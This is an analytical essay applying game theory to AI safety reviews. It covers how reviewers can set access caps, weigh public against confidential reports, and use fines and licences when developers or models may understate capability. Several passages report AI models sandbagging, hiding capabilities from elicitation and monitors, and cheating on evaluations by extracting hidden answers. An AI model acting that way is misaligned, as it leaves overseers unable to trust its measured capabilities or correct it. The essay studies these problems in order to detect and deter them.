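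If bias shrinks with capability, the condition holds. For example, with b(c) = 0.5 − 0.4c, the ideal cap rises to 0.90 for the most capable AI. A weaker, more biased AI would like that cap too, but it can't pass the tests. The situation is worse when bias grows with capability, as in b(c) = 0.4c − 0.1.

| Capability c | Bias b(c) | 1 − b(c) | Ideal cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
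| 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The ideal cap peaks near 0.79 and then falls to 0.70. If the human offered these caps, an AI with a capability of 1 would fail enough tests to pass for one at 0.79. Bergemann and colleagues prove that, whenever bias rises with capability, the human can do no better by asking than by setting one common cap for every AI. If that cap binds at all, it is

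a\* = 1 − √E[b(c)² | c > a\*].

The cap affects only AIs capable of exceeding it, so the formula averages the squared bias of those AIs alone. Suppose capability is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. A cap of 0.75 then affects AIs with biases from 0.20 to 0.30. The square root of their average squared bias is about 0.25, which gives back a cap of 0.75.

In this example, the human loses very little by not knowing the AI's capability. The human's expected loss is 0.0396 without a cap, 0.0371 with the common cap and 0.0370 when the human knows every AI's capability. The ideal caps for the AIs affected lie between 0.70 and 0.79, so 0.75 works fairly well for all of them. In the yes-or-no example, the reviewer loses everything it could have gained from knowing θ, because safe and dangerous models need opposite decisions.

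Bergemann and colleagues also consider a bias that is greatest at middling capability. In one example, the ideal cap rises to 0.62, falls to 0.52 and then rises to 0.92 as capability increases. The human gives AIs in the middle the same cap, and the most capable AIs can get a looser one by proving how capable they are.

An AI need not understand any of this to behave as the model predicts. Bergemann and colleagues point out that if developers retrain or withdraw AIs they catch misbehaving, the misbehaviour that survives will be the kind they don't notice. They also acknowledge that their model is static, whereas a real reviewer would adjust the caps while watching the AI work. The model also requires the human to know how bias varies with capability.

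### What carries over to a company

A company can make its model look weaker than it is by testing badly or withholding results, just as an AI can imitate a weaker AI. If the company also wants as much access as it can get, the central argument applies to it too, and the reviewer can't lower access as proven capability rises. In the earlier access example, the safe level of access falls steadily as capability rises, so the reviewer can do no better than give every model the same access, 0.5, as it would with no report.

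A company's bias is also likely to grow with capability, which is the unfavourable case. A developer that counts a share k of the harm ignores (1 − k)θ, which is larger for more dangerous models, and a more capable model will usually earn more as well. Bergemann and colleagues motivate the favourable case with the idea that more capable AI systems might converge on human values, but this would not reduce the reason a company selling those systems has to want wide access.

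The model leaves out some of what a reviewer can do to a company. A reviewer can question the company's staff and inspect its files, and the company has money to lose, so penalties for false reports can change what it reports. In Proposition 3, the human has only the test scores and the caps.

Bergemann and colleagues' analysis also has only one reporter, the AI. They cite the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as real examples of permissions that depend on test results. In those policies the company sets the limits, so it takes the role that the human has in the analysis. An outside reviewer adds a second stage, because the company learns about the AI from its behaviour and then reports to the reviewer. If the AI hides a capability from the company, the company can honestly report a figure that is too low, and punishing companies for lying won't correct it.

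The claim that capability cannot be faked is also only roughly true of AI models. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the longest software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR's estimate was about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust.

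The problem affects more than one model and more than one evaluator. According to *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), every model the institute checked for cheating attempted it at least some of the time. Staff read the transcripts by hand to keep successful cheating out of the published results.

A developer has little reason to exaggerate danger to a safety reviewer, but inflated scores can still help one that wants a low estimate. It can blame an alarming score on cheating and so dispute even the lower bound. The reviewer then has to work out which successes were genuine, and may also have to decide whether the cheating was itself a sign of hacking ability.

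### When the reviewer knows how much can be hidden

The reviewer doesn't need perfect elicitation if it knows how much capability a developer can hide. Suppose θ is uniform again, t = 0.4, and a developer can make a model look at most 0.2 less capable than it is. The reviewer can then approve only models that score 0.2 or less. A model at 0.4 can be made to score 0.2, but a model at 0.5 can't score below 0.3. The reviewer therefore approves exactly the models it wants to and gets the full 0.08.

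Nobody knows the size of the gap. If the reviewer allows for 0.2 but developers can hide 0.5, it approves models up to 0.7 and its payoff falls to 0.035. If they can hide 0.6, its payoff is zero. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* therefore calls for either elicitation that gets close to the model's ceiling or a way to work out the ceiling from observed performance. It describes the science of elicitation as nascent. GPT-4 Turbo's jump from 5% to 100% shows how wrong an early guess about the gap can be.

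### Elicitation by the reviewer

The reviewer can run its own tests instead of relying on the developer's effort. Suppose its testers never raise a false alarm about a model below 0.4, but miss a share m of the models above it. If they miss dangerous models at random, those models average 0.7. The reviewer can approve every model that its testers don't flag if

0.4 × 0.2 − 0.6m × 0.3 ≥ 0,

or m ≤ 4/9. Its testers therefore have to catch at least 56% of dangerous models. If they catch 90%, the reviewer's payoff is 0.062, more than three-quarters of what it would get by seeing θ.

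Assuming that testers miss models at random is optimistic, because more capable models may be better at hiding what they can do. If the testers miss only the most dangerous models, they have to catch about 75% before the reviewer can act on their results. A reviewer that doesn't know m can't tell whether the testers have reached either figure.

The evidence on detecting hidden capabilities is discouraging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which hid capabilities, and another team tried to identify which ones. The investigators had full access to the models but at first couldn't train them. They classified only one of the five correctly and wrongly accused all three honest models. When they could also train the models, they classified two correctly. Five models and one team of investigators are too few to establish a reliable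 detection rate. The study also represents a hard case, in which a malicious developer builds models to fool its reviewers.

Training was much better at recovering hidden capabilities than at identifying the models that had hidden them. Training on a single correct demonstration of a test task restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved honest models too, which made it hard to tell which models had been sandbagging. A reviewer who only wants to know how dangerous a model could be has less need to make that distinction. If a little training reveals a dangerous capability, someone else with the same access could probably reveal it too.

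This method needs someone who can supply correct answers. Barnett and Thiergart point out that no examples of correct answers exist for abilities beyond human skill or for kinds of attack that nobody has thought of. A model may also resist the training. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) found that models built for the study could resist elicitation by reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, though simple forms of resistance were detectable.

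For some risks, the reviewer doesn't need an upper bound on the model's capabilities. Barnett and Thiergart argue that if the danger is criminals misusing a model, evaluators only need to be better than the criminals at finding its dangerous capabilities. Evaluators can get an advantage from tools that outsiders lack, such as a version of the model without safety training. They lose that advantage if someone steals or publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. They may also be less capable than a hostile state. The argument doesn't cover an AI that acts on its own, because it might use abilities that no human managed to bring out.

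### Access to the model

To evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received both the final model and a version without the usual guardrails, along with the model's unedited written reasoning. That reasoning may reveal a decision to underperform. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) reports that an automated review of the reasoning of GPT-5, an earlier OpenAI model, helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be strategically underperforming.

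However, a model doesn't always write down such a decision. In most of the GPT-6 Astra sessions where OpenAI's researchers noticed the problem, the reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors didn't flag the behaviour. Comparing a suspect model with a known weak one can't prove that the suspect is weak too. *What Lies Beyond Perception* builds on the principle that a judge can certify that two things differ but not that they are the same. Even if the two models perform alike on every test the reviewer runs, another test might separate them.

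Even with this access, METR relied partly on the developer's word. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" increased METR's confidence that its measurements of GPT-5 weren't misleading. METR's own measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol were too uncertain to use, so it relied on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model was not far beyond its rivals. Before a reviewer reads any report, a trend narrows the range of capability levels it has to consider, but the trend is least reliable when a model makes an unusual jump.

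### Records of the effort made

OpenAI states in its guidance on third-party evaluations that "capability claims are only as strong as the elicitation behind them". It wants evaluators to report their elicitation strategy, the software they used to run the model, and the budget or effort they allowed. *Frontier Lag* (2026) similarly argues that when an academic paper doesn't describe its elicitation, a claim it makes about a model's capabilities is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

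Records of effort are valuable because a developer can leave effort out of them but can't exaggerate it. A log of 500 hours of serious attempts proves that the developer spent at least that long, and a developer that wants to be believed has every reason to show it. The reasoning behind full disclosure therefore applies to effort, though it didn't apply to capability. If a developer documents only 50 hours, the reviewer can assume that it spent no more than that and discount the low score accordingly.

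The log has to cover successes as well as failures. A developer could document 500 hours of failed attempts and leave out a successful one, so the reviewer needs some assurance that the record is complete. Hours also measure effort better than skill, since a weak team can work for a long time without eliciting a capability the model has. Thorough elicitation is expensive, so a small developer with a safe model may be unable to afford the proof that a large one can offer.

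A complete record might also help a reviewer that has no access to the model. Dyer and colleagues propose a statistical test that uses only the sequence of scores to distinguish sandbagging from incompetence. When the limit on its total score is lenient, their simulated agent scores highly at first and then holds back as it approaches the limit, which leaves a visible drop in its scores. They have tried the test only on simulated agents, and a model that imitated a weaker one from the first question would leave no such drop.

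## Reports that investors and rival developers also care about

A developer may want to look harmless to its reviewer but formidable to its investors, who pay more for a company with a highly capable model. Farrell and Gibbons (1989) studied how a second listener changes what a speaker can credibly say in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*. In their model, one of two possible facts is true, and each listener chooses between two actions.

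Suppose a model's capability is either low or high, and only the developer knows which. The reviewer approves a model it believes has low capability and blocks one it believes has high capability. Investors put in extra money if they believe the capability is high. As before, a developer that talks only to the reviewer says "low" whatever the truth, so the reviewer learns nothing. If it talks only to investors, it always says "high", and they learn nothing either.

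### When one public report is truthful

Suppose the developer must make one statement that both audiences hear. Saying "high" instead of "low" brings in investment worth I but loses the approval. Let that loss be L(high) for a developer whose model has high capability and L(low) for one whose model has low capability.

A developer with a high model tells the truth if the investment is worth at least as much as the approval, I ≥ L(high). A developer with a low model tells the truth if the approval is worth at least as much as the investment, L(low) ≥ I. Both are truthful only if

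L(high) ≤ I ≤ L(low).

Suppose I is 5 and the approval loss is 4 for a high model and 6 for a low one. The table also shows what happens if the two losses are swapped.

| True capability | Investor gain from "high" | Approval loss from "high" | Net gain from "high" | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5 | 4 | +1 | "High" |
| Low | 5 | 6 | −1 | "Low" |
| High, losses reversed | 5 | 6 | −1 | "Low" |
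| Low, losses reversed | 5 | 4 | +1 | "High" |

With the original losses, both developers tell the truth, though neither would in private. Farrell and Gibbons call this *mutual discipline*. If the losses are reversed, each developer wants to be mistaken for the other. The audiences can't fix this by reading "low" as "high", because the developers would then swap their reports.

Which order is more realistic depends on why the developer values approval. A developer that expects to pay for some of the harm, or cares about it, gains less from deploying a dangerous model, which gives the favourable order. But a more capable model usually earns more, which gives the unfavourable order. If the developer bears little of the harm, the effect of higher earnings is likely to be stronger.

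Truthful reporting can still work in the unfavourable order if investors eventually find out how capable the model is. Suppose a false claim of high capability brings in money worth 3, because investors leave when the product disappoints, while a true claim brings in 7. A developer with a high-capability model will then give up an approval worth 6 to gain 7, but one with a low-capability model won't give up an approval worth 4 to gain 3.

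Even in the favourable order, I has to stay between 4 and 6 for the reports to be informative. If an investment boom raises I to 7, every developer says "high", and if a slump lowers it to 3, every developer says "low". The reviewer would therefore have to follow the capital markets to know whether to believe a safety report.

Farrell and Gibbons also assume that neither listener cares what the other does. Investors in an AI company care whether the reviewer blocks a model, because a blocked model brings in no sales. They may still pay for evidence that the company can build strong models, but if the veto lowers I below 4, every developer goes back to reporting "low".

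### When the developer prefers to say nothing

A developer might be better off if neither audience learned the truth. With the original numbers, a truthful public report gives a developer 5, from investors, if its model is high-capability, and 6, from approval, if its model is low-capability. How much a developer gets from staying silent depends on how both audiences respond.

| Without a report | Payoff with a high model | Payoff with a low model |
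|---|---|---|
| Reviewer blocks, investors stay out | 0 | 0 |
| Reviewer blocks, investors pay | 5 | 5 |
| Reviewer approves, investors stay out | 4 | 6 |
| Reviewer approves, investors pay | 9 | 11 |
| *Truthful public report* | *5* | *6* |

A developer facing a lenient reviewer and optimistic investors already has approval and money, so it prefers to say nothing. Farrell and Gibbons expect a speaker in this position to avoid public statements, though it may be happy to make meaningless ones in private. The developer loses this reason to stay silent if the reviewer blocks deployment by default.

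If both audiences would act as if the model were highly capable, or both as if it were less capable, Farrell and Gibbons expect the truth to come out. A developer that would gain from correcting them can point out that it would have a reason to make its claim only if the claim were true. The audiences can check that argument themselves. When silence already leads each audience to act as the developer wants, the developer has no reason to make the argument.

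Opposing pressures can also lead every company to do the same thing. *Capital Structure with Countervailing Incentives* (Spiegel and Spulber, 1997) studies regulated firms that want investors to think they are valuable and regulators to think their costs are high. These firms signal through their mix of debt and equity. When the planned investment is large, high-cost and low-cost firms choose the same mix, so neither investors nor regulators can learn anything about a firm's costs from it.

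### Confidential or public reports

If the reviewer lets developers report in confidence, they can claim low capabilities to the reviewer and high capabilities to investors. Requiring developers to give both audiences the same report can therefore make the report more credible. Some frontier AI developers keep parts of their risk reports confidential, which a later section covers.

Publicity can also lead a developer to lie when it would have been honest in private. Suppose a developer shares enough of the reviewer's concern to prefer not to deploy a high model. Approval is worth 3 to it if the model is low and −2 if the model is high, so it tells the reviewer the truth in confidence. If it has to report publicly and investors will pay 5 for a high model, it says "high" even when its model is low, because it gains 5 and gives up only 3. The reviewer then can't tell which models are safe.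 Farrell and Gibbons call this *subversion*. Their example is a letter of recommendation, whose writer may be less honest if the candidate will read it. If investors would pay only 2, the developer would be truthful in public, and investors would also learn whether the model is high or low.

Whether a report should be public or confidential therefore depends on the developer. If the developer would mislead the reviewer in private, a public report is more useful, provided the developer's gain from investors is in the right range. A confidential report is safer when the developer already shares the reviewer's concern but is under heavy pressure to impress investors.

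A developer might publish "low" and privately tell investors "high". Investors should ignore that claim if it comes without evidence, because every developer would say the same. A private demonstration is more credible, since a developer can hide a capability but can't easily fake one. Once investors have seen the model work, the developer has no reason to admit the capability in public. The reviewer can prevent this by requiring developers to show it whatever they show investors. A developer with a low model has nothing to demonstrate, so the only remaining condition is that the investor gain, I, is at least L(high). With the reversed losses, a gain of 7 would be enough.

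*How to talk to multiple audiences* (Goltsman and Pavlov, 2011) extends the analysis to a continuous scale like the one for access levels. When the speaker cares equally about two listeners and losses are squared, public talk works as if there were one listener with the average of their biases. Biases of −½ and +½ average to zero, so the speaker can tell both listeners the exact truth in public, even though it can't tell either of them anything in private.

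Opposing biases help even when they only partly cancel. Suppose the developer's bias is 0.3 towards the reviewer and 0.2 in the opposite direction towards investors. It can convey nothing to the reviewer in private, but its average bias in public is 0.05, so there it can report in the three bands worked out earlier. Goltsman and Pavlov also find that a speaker can often convey more by combining the two channels, for example by announcing a broad band publicly and giving each listener more detail in private.

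### An experiment with two audiences

Battaglini and Makarov (2010), in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, tested Farrell and Gibbons's predictions on 48 Princeton students. The sender saw a state, either heads or tails, and sent a message to one or two receivers. In the mutual-discipline game, telling the truth gained the sender 20 points with one receiver and lost 10 with the other. Senders told the truth 94% of the time in public, but 43% and 63% of the time when they faced each receiver alone. A developer's incentives are likely to be less clear, because the students knew every payoff and telling the truth in public always earned far more points than lying.

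Receivers did less well. In another game, the sender had a strong reason to be honest with one receiver and a weaker reason to mislead the other. Senders told the truth 92% of the time, but the receiver with opposed interests acted on the message only 17% of the time. Battaglini and Makarov suggest that these receivers considered their own conflict with the sender and ignored the other receiver. Receivers made fewer mistakes with experience. A safety reviewer could make the same mistake by dismissing a public admission because the developer usually has a reason to mislead the reviewer.

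### Rival developers advising one regulator

Rival developers are another possible source of information. They may understand the technology as well as the developer does and have different interests.

In Callander and Li's model, a regulator hears from an incumbent that dominates the existing market and several entrants that earn nothing in it. If the regulator approves the new technology, each firm launches a product of random quality. The firm with the best product takes the whole market and earns a profit equal to that product's quality. Every firm knows the quality of every product, but the regulator knows only the probability of each quality. Each firm recommends approval or prohibition, or stays quiet if neither would earn it anything.

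An entrant with the best product therefore recommends approval however bad that product is, so the regulator learns from its recommendation which firm would win the market, but not how good the product is. The incumbent recommends approval only if it would win with a product better than its current one. The regulator also wants better products, so it can trust that recommendation. But the incumbent keeps quiet about good innovations that would let a rival win the market.

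Suppose each firm's new product has a 50% chance of being better than the incumbent's current one. With n firms, the chance that at least one new product is better is 1 − ½ⁿ. Each firm is equally likely to have the best one, so the chance that the incumbent recommends approval is

(1 − ½ⁿ)/n.

| Number of firms | Chance that the best new product beats the current one | Chance that the incumbent recommends approval |
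|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 38% |
| 3 | 88% | 29% |
| 5 | 97% | 19% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 10% |

A regulator concerned mainly with avoiding harm approves only if the incumbent recommends approval. With n firms, the chance of approval is at most 1/n, the chance that the incumbent has the best product, so it tends to zero as the number of firms grows. Meanwhile, the best new product gets better on average.

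With enough firms, a less cautious regulator approves by default, because the best of many products is probably good. It rejects only if no firm recommends approval, since it can then infer that the incumbent would win but with a worse product than it sells now. This happens less often as firms are added, so the regulator is less likely to stop a harmful innovation.

Callander and Li illustrate the incumbent's influence with FM radio. In the 1930s, the US broadcaster RCA told the Federal Communications Commission that FM would interfere with AM radio and television. The commission restricted FM, delaying its spread by more than a decade, and RCA profited when FM finally arrived. In the model, even a regulator acting in the public interest would listen mainly to the incumbent, so the episode need not mean that the commission was serving the industry's leader.

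The model fits a decision about a whole technology better than a review of one company's AI, because approving that AI needn't open the market to other companies. It also assumes that the most profitable product is the best for society. If the most capable AI is both the most profitable and the most dangerous, an incumbent would recommend it too, and its advice would be much less useful to a safety reviewer.

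### Can several developers reveal the truth?

Callander and Li's result applies to innovations that are hard to reverse and firms that have no hard evidence to show. It also depends on which equilibrium Callander and Li choose. With three or more firms, another equilibrium has every firm recommending what is best for society. No firm gains by lying in that equilibrium, because the regulator can see that the firm disagrees with the rest and ignore it.

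They set this equilibrium aside because it requires firms that will earn nothing either way to lobby for the winner's benefit, and they think such firms would stay out of the process. That is reasonable when lobbying is voluntary, but it doesn't apply when a reviewer can require every developer to answer.

A reviewer can sometimes get truthful reports from just two informed developers. If both know the safe level of access for a technology and both want more than that, the reviewer could grant the lower of the two levels they report. If one tells the truth, the other can't raise access by exaggerating and doesn't want to lower it, so it may as well be truthful too. But Battaglini (1999) shows that such arrangements are fragile. If the developers collude, both can report the level they want and get it. If they sometimes make mistakes, a low report may be wrong, so the reviewer shouldn't always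 believe it, and the developers again have a reason to exaggerate.

*Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) finds that when the decision has two dimensions, full revelation is generally possible however large the conflict of interest. Suppose a reviewer has to set separate limits on an AI technology's use in biology and in cybersecurity. One developer wants a looser limit on biology but agrees with the reviewer about cybersecurity, and the other wants a looser limit on cybersecurity but agrees about biology. The reviewer can ask each developer only about the subject on which that developer agrees with the reviewer, so neither can influence the limit it wants to loosen.

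The preferences don't have to divide this neatly. With squared losses, if the developers' biases point in different directions, the reviewer can find a question for each developer that it has no reason to answer falsely. This method still works with small errors and collusion. It fails if both developers want to loosen the two limits in the same proportion, as two companies with similar businesses might. The developers must also know the same facts, and the reviewer must set the limits separately, so the method doesn't help much with a single yes-or-no decision about a secret model.

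If the information has only one dimension, the reviewer can split it artificially. Ambrus and Lu (2013), in *Almost Fully Revealing Cheap Talk with Imperfectly Informed Senders*, divide the possible facts into many small cells and give each a two-digit label. One expert reports the first digit and the other the second. They arrange the labels so that a lie about either digit points to a distant cell, which would hurt the liar. The reviewer can learn almost everything even if the experts occasionally make mistakes, but only if the range of possible facts is large compared with the experts' biases. This wouldn't deter a developer that wants full release whatever the facts.

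Adding developers doesn't necessarily help the reviewer when they have similar interests and each has only a rough idea of the danger. Chen (2025), in *Communication with Multiple Senders*, studies a decision-maker who counts advisers' recommendations for a proposal and favours it in more circumstances than they do. In a safety review, the proposal could be a ban on a technology, which the reviewer wants if the technology is moderately or highly dangerous and the developers want only if it is highly dangerous.

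A developer's vote matters only when it would tip the reviewer's decision. If many developers vote according to their own test results, the count is that close only when the technology is at most moderately dangerous. The developer doesn't want a ban in that case, so it votes against one even if its own tests were alarming. Chen proves that each message conveys almost nothing when there are many advisers, and that the decision-maker can't fully learn the truth however many it consults. The decision-maker could get its best outcome by committing in advance to choose at random between two voting rules, one of which gives the advisers a reason to be honest.

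### Callander and Li's remedies

Callander and Li suggest three ways to get more out of the incumbent's information, and develop them mainly for a regulator that puts avoiding harm first.

One option is to give the incumbent a temporary monopoly over the new technology. The incumbent may then recommend an innovation even if a rival will eventually take the market. Suppose a payoff next year is worth 90% of the same payoff today. If the incumbent expects to lose the market when its monopoly ends, it recommends approval only if the new product earns at least 2.4 times its current profit under a five-year monopoly, or 1.5 times under a ten-year one. A longer monopoly therefore gets more information from the incumbent but delays the better product. The arrangement resembles a patent, except that it protects a firm that may have lost the innovation race.

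Another option is to let entrants compete in the existing market first. The winner then has profits to lose, so the regulator can trust its recommendation as it would have trusted the old incumbent's. An AI start-up might similarly gain credibility by building a business on models the reviewer already accepts. The drawback is that a stronger firm in the existing market is less likely to find the new technology an improvement.

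The third is to let the incumbent buy the entrant with the best product. The entrant can't persuade the regulator to approve its product, but the incumbent can, and owning the product gives the incumbent a reason to recommend it. In the model, the best product then reaches the market whenever it is better than the current one. However, the incumbent pays nothing for the entrant, because the entrant's product is worthless without approval. Callander and Li acknowledge that entrants who expected this would have no reason to innovate.

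A temporary monopoly and a takeover both strengthen the incumbent. In *Regulating AI*, Callander (2025) warns that AI companies can turn market power into political power and then block regulation. Callander suggests keeping the parts of the industry with the most money in separate firms from the parts with many jobs and public sympathy. Companies might also reveal more through lobbying if they wanted the regulator to do different things, but adding firms with the same interests wouldn't achieve this.

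## Audits, fines and approval rules fixed in advance

A reviewer that can only approve or block cannot punish a false report, so a developer with a dangerous model loses nothing by lying. Later reviews can deter lying, but only if the developer cares enough about future approvals. A fine can deter even a developer that expects only one review.

Suppose approval is worth V to the developer, however dangerous its model is. If the developer admits the danger, the reviewer blocks the model and the developer gets 0. If it lies, the reviewer catches the lie with probability p before the developer has earned anything, blocks the model and imposes a fine, F. Otherwise the developer gets V. Lying pays when

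(1 − p)V > pF.

With V = 100 and p = 0.2, a developer who lies has an 80% chance of gaining 100 and a 20% chance of paying a fine of F. The fine must be at least 400 to deter lying.

| Chance of catching a lie | Smallest fine that deters it, if approval is worth 100 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100 |
| 20% | 400 |
| 10% | 900 |
| 1% | 9,900 |

A reviewer with good testers but no power to fine has to catch at least 56% of dangerous models before it can approve the ones its testers don't flag. With a fine of 400, catching 20% is enough, because developers with dangerous models no longer gain by lying about them. The reviewer then approves exactly the models below 0.4 and gets the full 0.08.

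The reviewer should choose what to check after reading the report. If a report makes ten claims and the reviewer has time to check one, a developer that could pick the claim would pick a true one. If the reviewer picks at random, it has a 10% chance of catching a single false claim, so deterring it would take a fine of 900. With three false claims, the chance of catching one is 30%, and a fine of about 233 would be enough.

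Auditors also sometimes accuse honest developers of lying. If this happens with probability e, a developer with a safe model will apply only if (1 − e)V is at least eF. At a fine of 400, it stops applying once e exceeds 20%. As long as auditors are more likely to accuse a liar than an honest developer, some fine will deter liars without discouraging honest developers from applying. For example, if auditors catch 20% of liars and wrongly accuse 15% of honest developers, any fine between 400 and about 567 works.

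A fine also works only if the reviewer keeps auditing. Once every developer reports honestly, audits cost money and find nothing, so the reviewer is tempted to stop. Developers would then start lying again. Suppose an audit costs the reviewer 0.02, reveals whether a claim is true, and saves the reviewer 0.3 on average when the claim is false. A reviewer that hasn't committed to an audit rate will audit only if at least one in 15 "low risk" claims is false. To eliminate lying, the reviewer has to fix the audit rate in advance and stick to it.

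### Companies that cannot pay and lies discovered late

A fine can't take more than the company owns. If the developer has assets of A, even a fine that takes everything deters lying only when p is at least V/(V + A). With V = 100, deterring a company with assets of 100 requires at least a 50% chance of detection, and deterring one with assets of 25 requires at least 80%. Fines are therefore weakest against a start-up whose future depends on one model. The reviewer could demand a deposit before the review, but that would exclude companies that can't raise the money, including those with safe models.

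If the reviewer discovers the lie only after the developer has earned its profit, the fine has to be larger. The developer keeps V even if it is caught, so F must be at least V/p, or 500 in the example. If the developer also pays the fine five years later, and values a payment next year at 90% of the same payment now, the minimum rises to about 847. A company that has already paid its profits to shareholders may not have that much left. By then the model may also have caused harm that an audit before release could have prevented.

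The reviewer must also decide whether to punish honest mistakes. Fining every inaccurate report gives developers a reason to test thoroughly, and the reviewer doesn't have to prove intent. But a developer that can't be sure it has found everything its model can do would risk a fine whatever it reported, and might not apply for approval even if the model were safe.

### Exaggeration that deceives nobody

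So far, the fine has been the same for a lie of any size. Kartik studies the case where larger lies are worse for the liar, for example because penalties rise steeply with the size of the misstatement.

On the scale of access used earlier, the reviewer wants to allow the safe level, s, and the developer wants s + b. With a bias of b = 0.25, the reviewer learns nothing from the developer's reports if false reports carry no penalty. Suppose instead that the developer faces a penalty of k times the square of the gap between the level it claims and the true one, with k = 1.

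A very small exaggeration carries almost no penalty, so developers still exaggerate and the reviewer still discounts their claims. A developer that told the truth would therefore look worse than it is.

The size of the exaggeration follows from a small change. Let r be the developer's claim, and r′ the rate at which claims rise with s. To pass for a developer whose safe level is higher by a tiny amount ε, it must raise its claim by r′ε. The extra access is worth 2bε to it, and the bigger lie costs 2k(r − s)r′ε. In equilibrium these are equal, so

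r′ = b / (k(r − s)).

The developer with the most dangerous model truthfully claims s = 0, since the reviewer can't think any worse of it. For safer models, the exaggeration grows towards b/k, which is 0.25 here.

| True safe level | Level claimed | Access allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Above 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

Below s = 0.66, the reviewer can work out the true level from the claim. Above it, every developer claims to have a perfectly safe model, and the reviewer allows the average safe level for the group. Claims can't go above 1, so developers with safer models can't distinguish themselves by exaggerating more. Kartik proves that this bunching at the top occurs however large the penalty for lying is, provided that no claim carries a smaller penalty than the truth for the safest type.

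The reviewer's expected loss in this example is 0.003, compared with 0.083 when lying is free. Developers pay for exaggerations that fool nobody because any developer that stopped alone would be worse off. If lying costs a tenth as much (k = 0.1), only developers with s below about 0.12 reveal their true levels, and the reviewer's loss rises to 0.056.

Lying costs also change the comparison with delegation. Without them, the reviewer does better by letting the developer choose the access level whenever the developer's reports can convey any information. Kartik's calculations for this example show that once k is at least 0.25, hearing reports is better than delegating, whatever the developer's bias.

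A yes-or-no reviewer can use lying costs too. Suppose that claiming a capability level 0.2 below the truth costs a developer exactly as much as approval is worth. A reviewer that wants to block models above 0.4 can then do so by approving only claims of 0.2 or less, because a developer above 0.4 would lose more by making such a claim than it would gain from approval. Developers between 0.2 and 0.4 have to understate their models' capability to get the approval they deserve. If the reviewer took their reports literally and punished every understatement, it would punish these developers for following its own rule.

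Some experimental evidence suggests that people are reluctant to lie even without fines. De Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011) let senders use free messages, spend money to make a message more credible, or do both. Senders preferred free messages and began to spend money only when their interests differed more from the receiver's. Kartik's model fitted the results best of the theories compared.

### Passing a test with two failing models

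Fines and audits depend on a rule that separates acceptable models from unacceptable ones. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) examines which rules can deter every noncompliant developer while keeping every compliant one, when the reviewer sees only noisy test results.

In their scheme, a developer pays a fee, C, and chooses a licence from a menu. The licence sets how much the developer may earn, up to a cap, R, based on how its model performs in tests. The scheme deters a failing developer if no licence lets it expect to recover the fee, and keeps a complying developer if at least one licence lets it expect to earn more than the fee. The fine in the earlier example works the same way, because the developer in effect bets that it will pass, gaining 100 if it does and losing 400 if it doesn't.

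Each model produces a distribution of test results. Singh and colleagues prove that a suitable menu exists if and only if the set of failing distributions is closed and convex (a *credal set*). Closed means the set includes its boundary, so a model exactly on the borderline fails. Convex means any random mixture of two failing distributions also fails.

Many ordinary rules don't meet the second condition. Suppose a model must refuse more than 80% of dangerous requests about biology and more than 80% of those about hacking. Each test sends one request, equally likely to be about either subject.

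| Service | Biology requests refused | Hacking requests refused | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 99% | 71% | Fail |
| Model B | 71% | 99% | Fail |
| Each request goes to A or B at random | 85% | 85% | Pass |

The combined service complies even though models A and B each fail and the developer has improved neither. No licence can admit the combined service while keeping both models out. The developer's expected earnings from the mixture are the average of its expected earnings from A and from B, so if the mixture recovers the fee, at least one of the failing models does too.

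The reviewer could close this loophole by treating every mixture of failing models as a failure. A model that refuses 80% of requests on one subject and 100% on the other fails the original rule. An even mixture of two such models, each weaker on a different subject, refuses 90% on both and would now fail too. To pass, a model would need an average refusal rate above 90%. That would block an honest developer whose single model refuses 85% on each subject. A rule that only required an average above 85% would also satisfy the theorem, but a model could pass it by refusing every biology request and just 72% of hacking requests.

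Checklists generally have this problem, even when each item would be enforceable by itself. The problem is less severe if the reviewer can run many independent tests on the same service, because the reviewer can then measure the two refusal rates separately and distinguish the mixture from either model. But the reviewer still has to decide whether a service built from two failing models should pass.

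Singh and colleagues tried their method on two image classifiers that distinguished land birds from water birds. In the training pictures, 95% of the water birds appeared against water, so a model could do well by using the background. One classifier relied heavily on that shortcut, and they had trained the other to rely on it less. The fee was 15 and the cap was 250. As test results accumulated, the better classifier's licence reached the cap, while the other never recovered its fee.

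The scheme relies on expected profit, so it assumes that developers know how their models will perform and won't enter if they would lose money on average. A developer that overrates the safety of its model may pay the fee and enter anyway.

### Charging for harm or limiting the first release

The latest version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (May 2026) treats over-optimism as the central problem. Guerreiro and colleagues compare limits on release with *Pigouvian taxes*, which charge a company for the harm it does to others.

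Suppose a developer can charge each user $1, and society expects each user to cause $1.50 of harm to other people. The developer expects only $0.50. If it has to pay for whatever harm occurs, it expects to keep $0.50 per user, so it releases a model that society expects to do more harm than good. Making it pay triple the harm would stop this developer. But the same rule would also stop a developer that shares society's estimates from releasing a different model that it expects to cause $0.60 of harm per user, which would be worth having.

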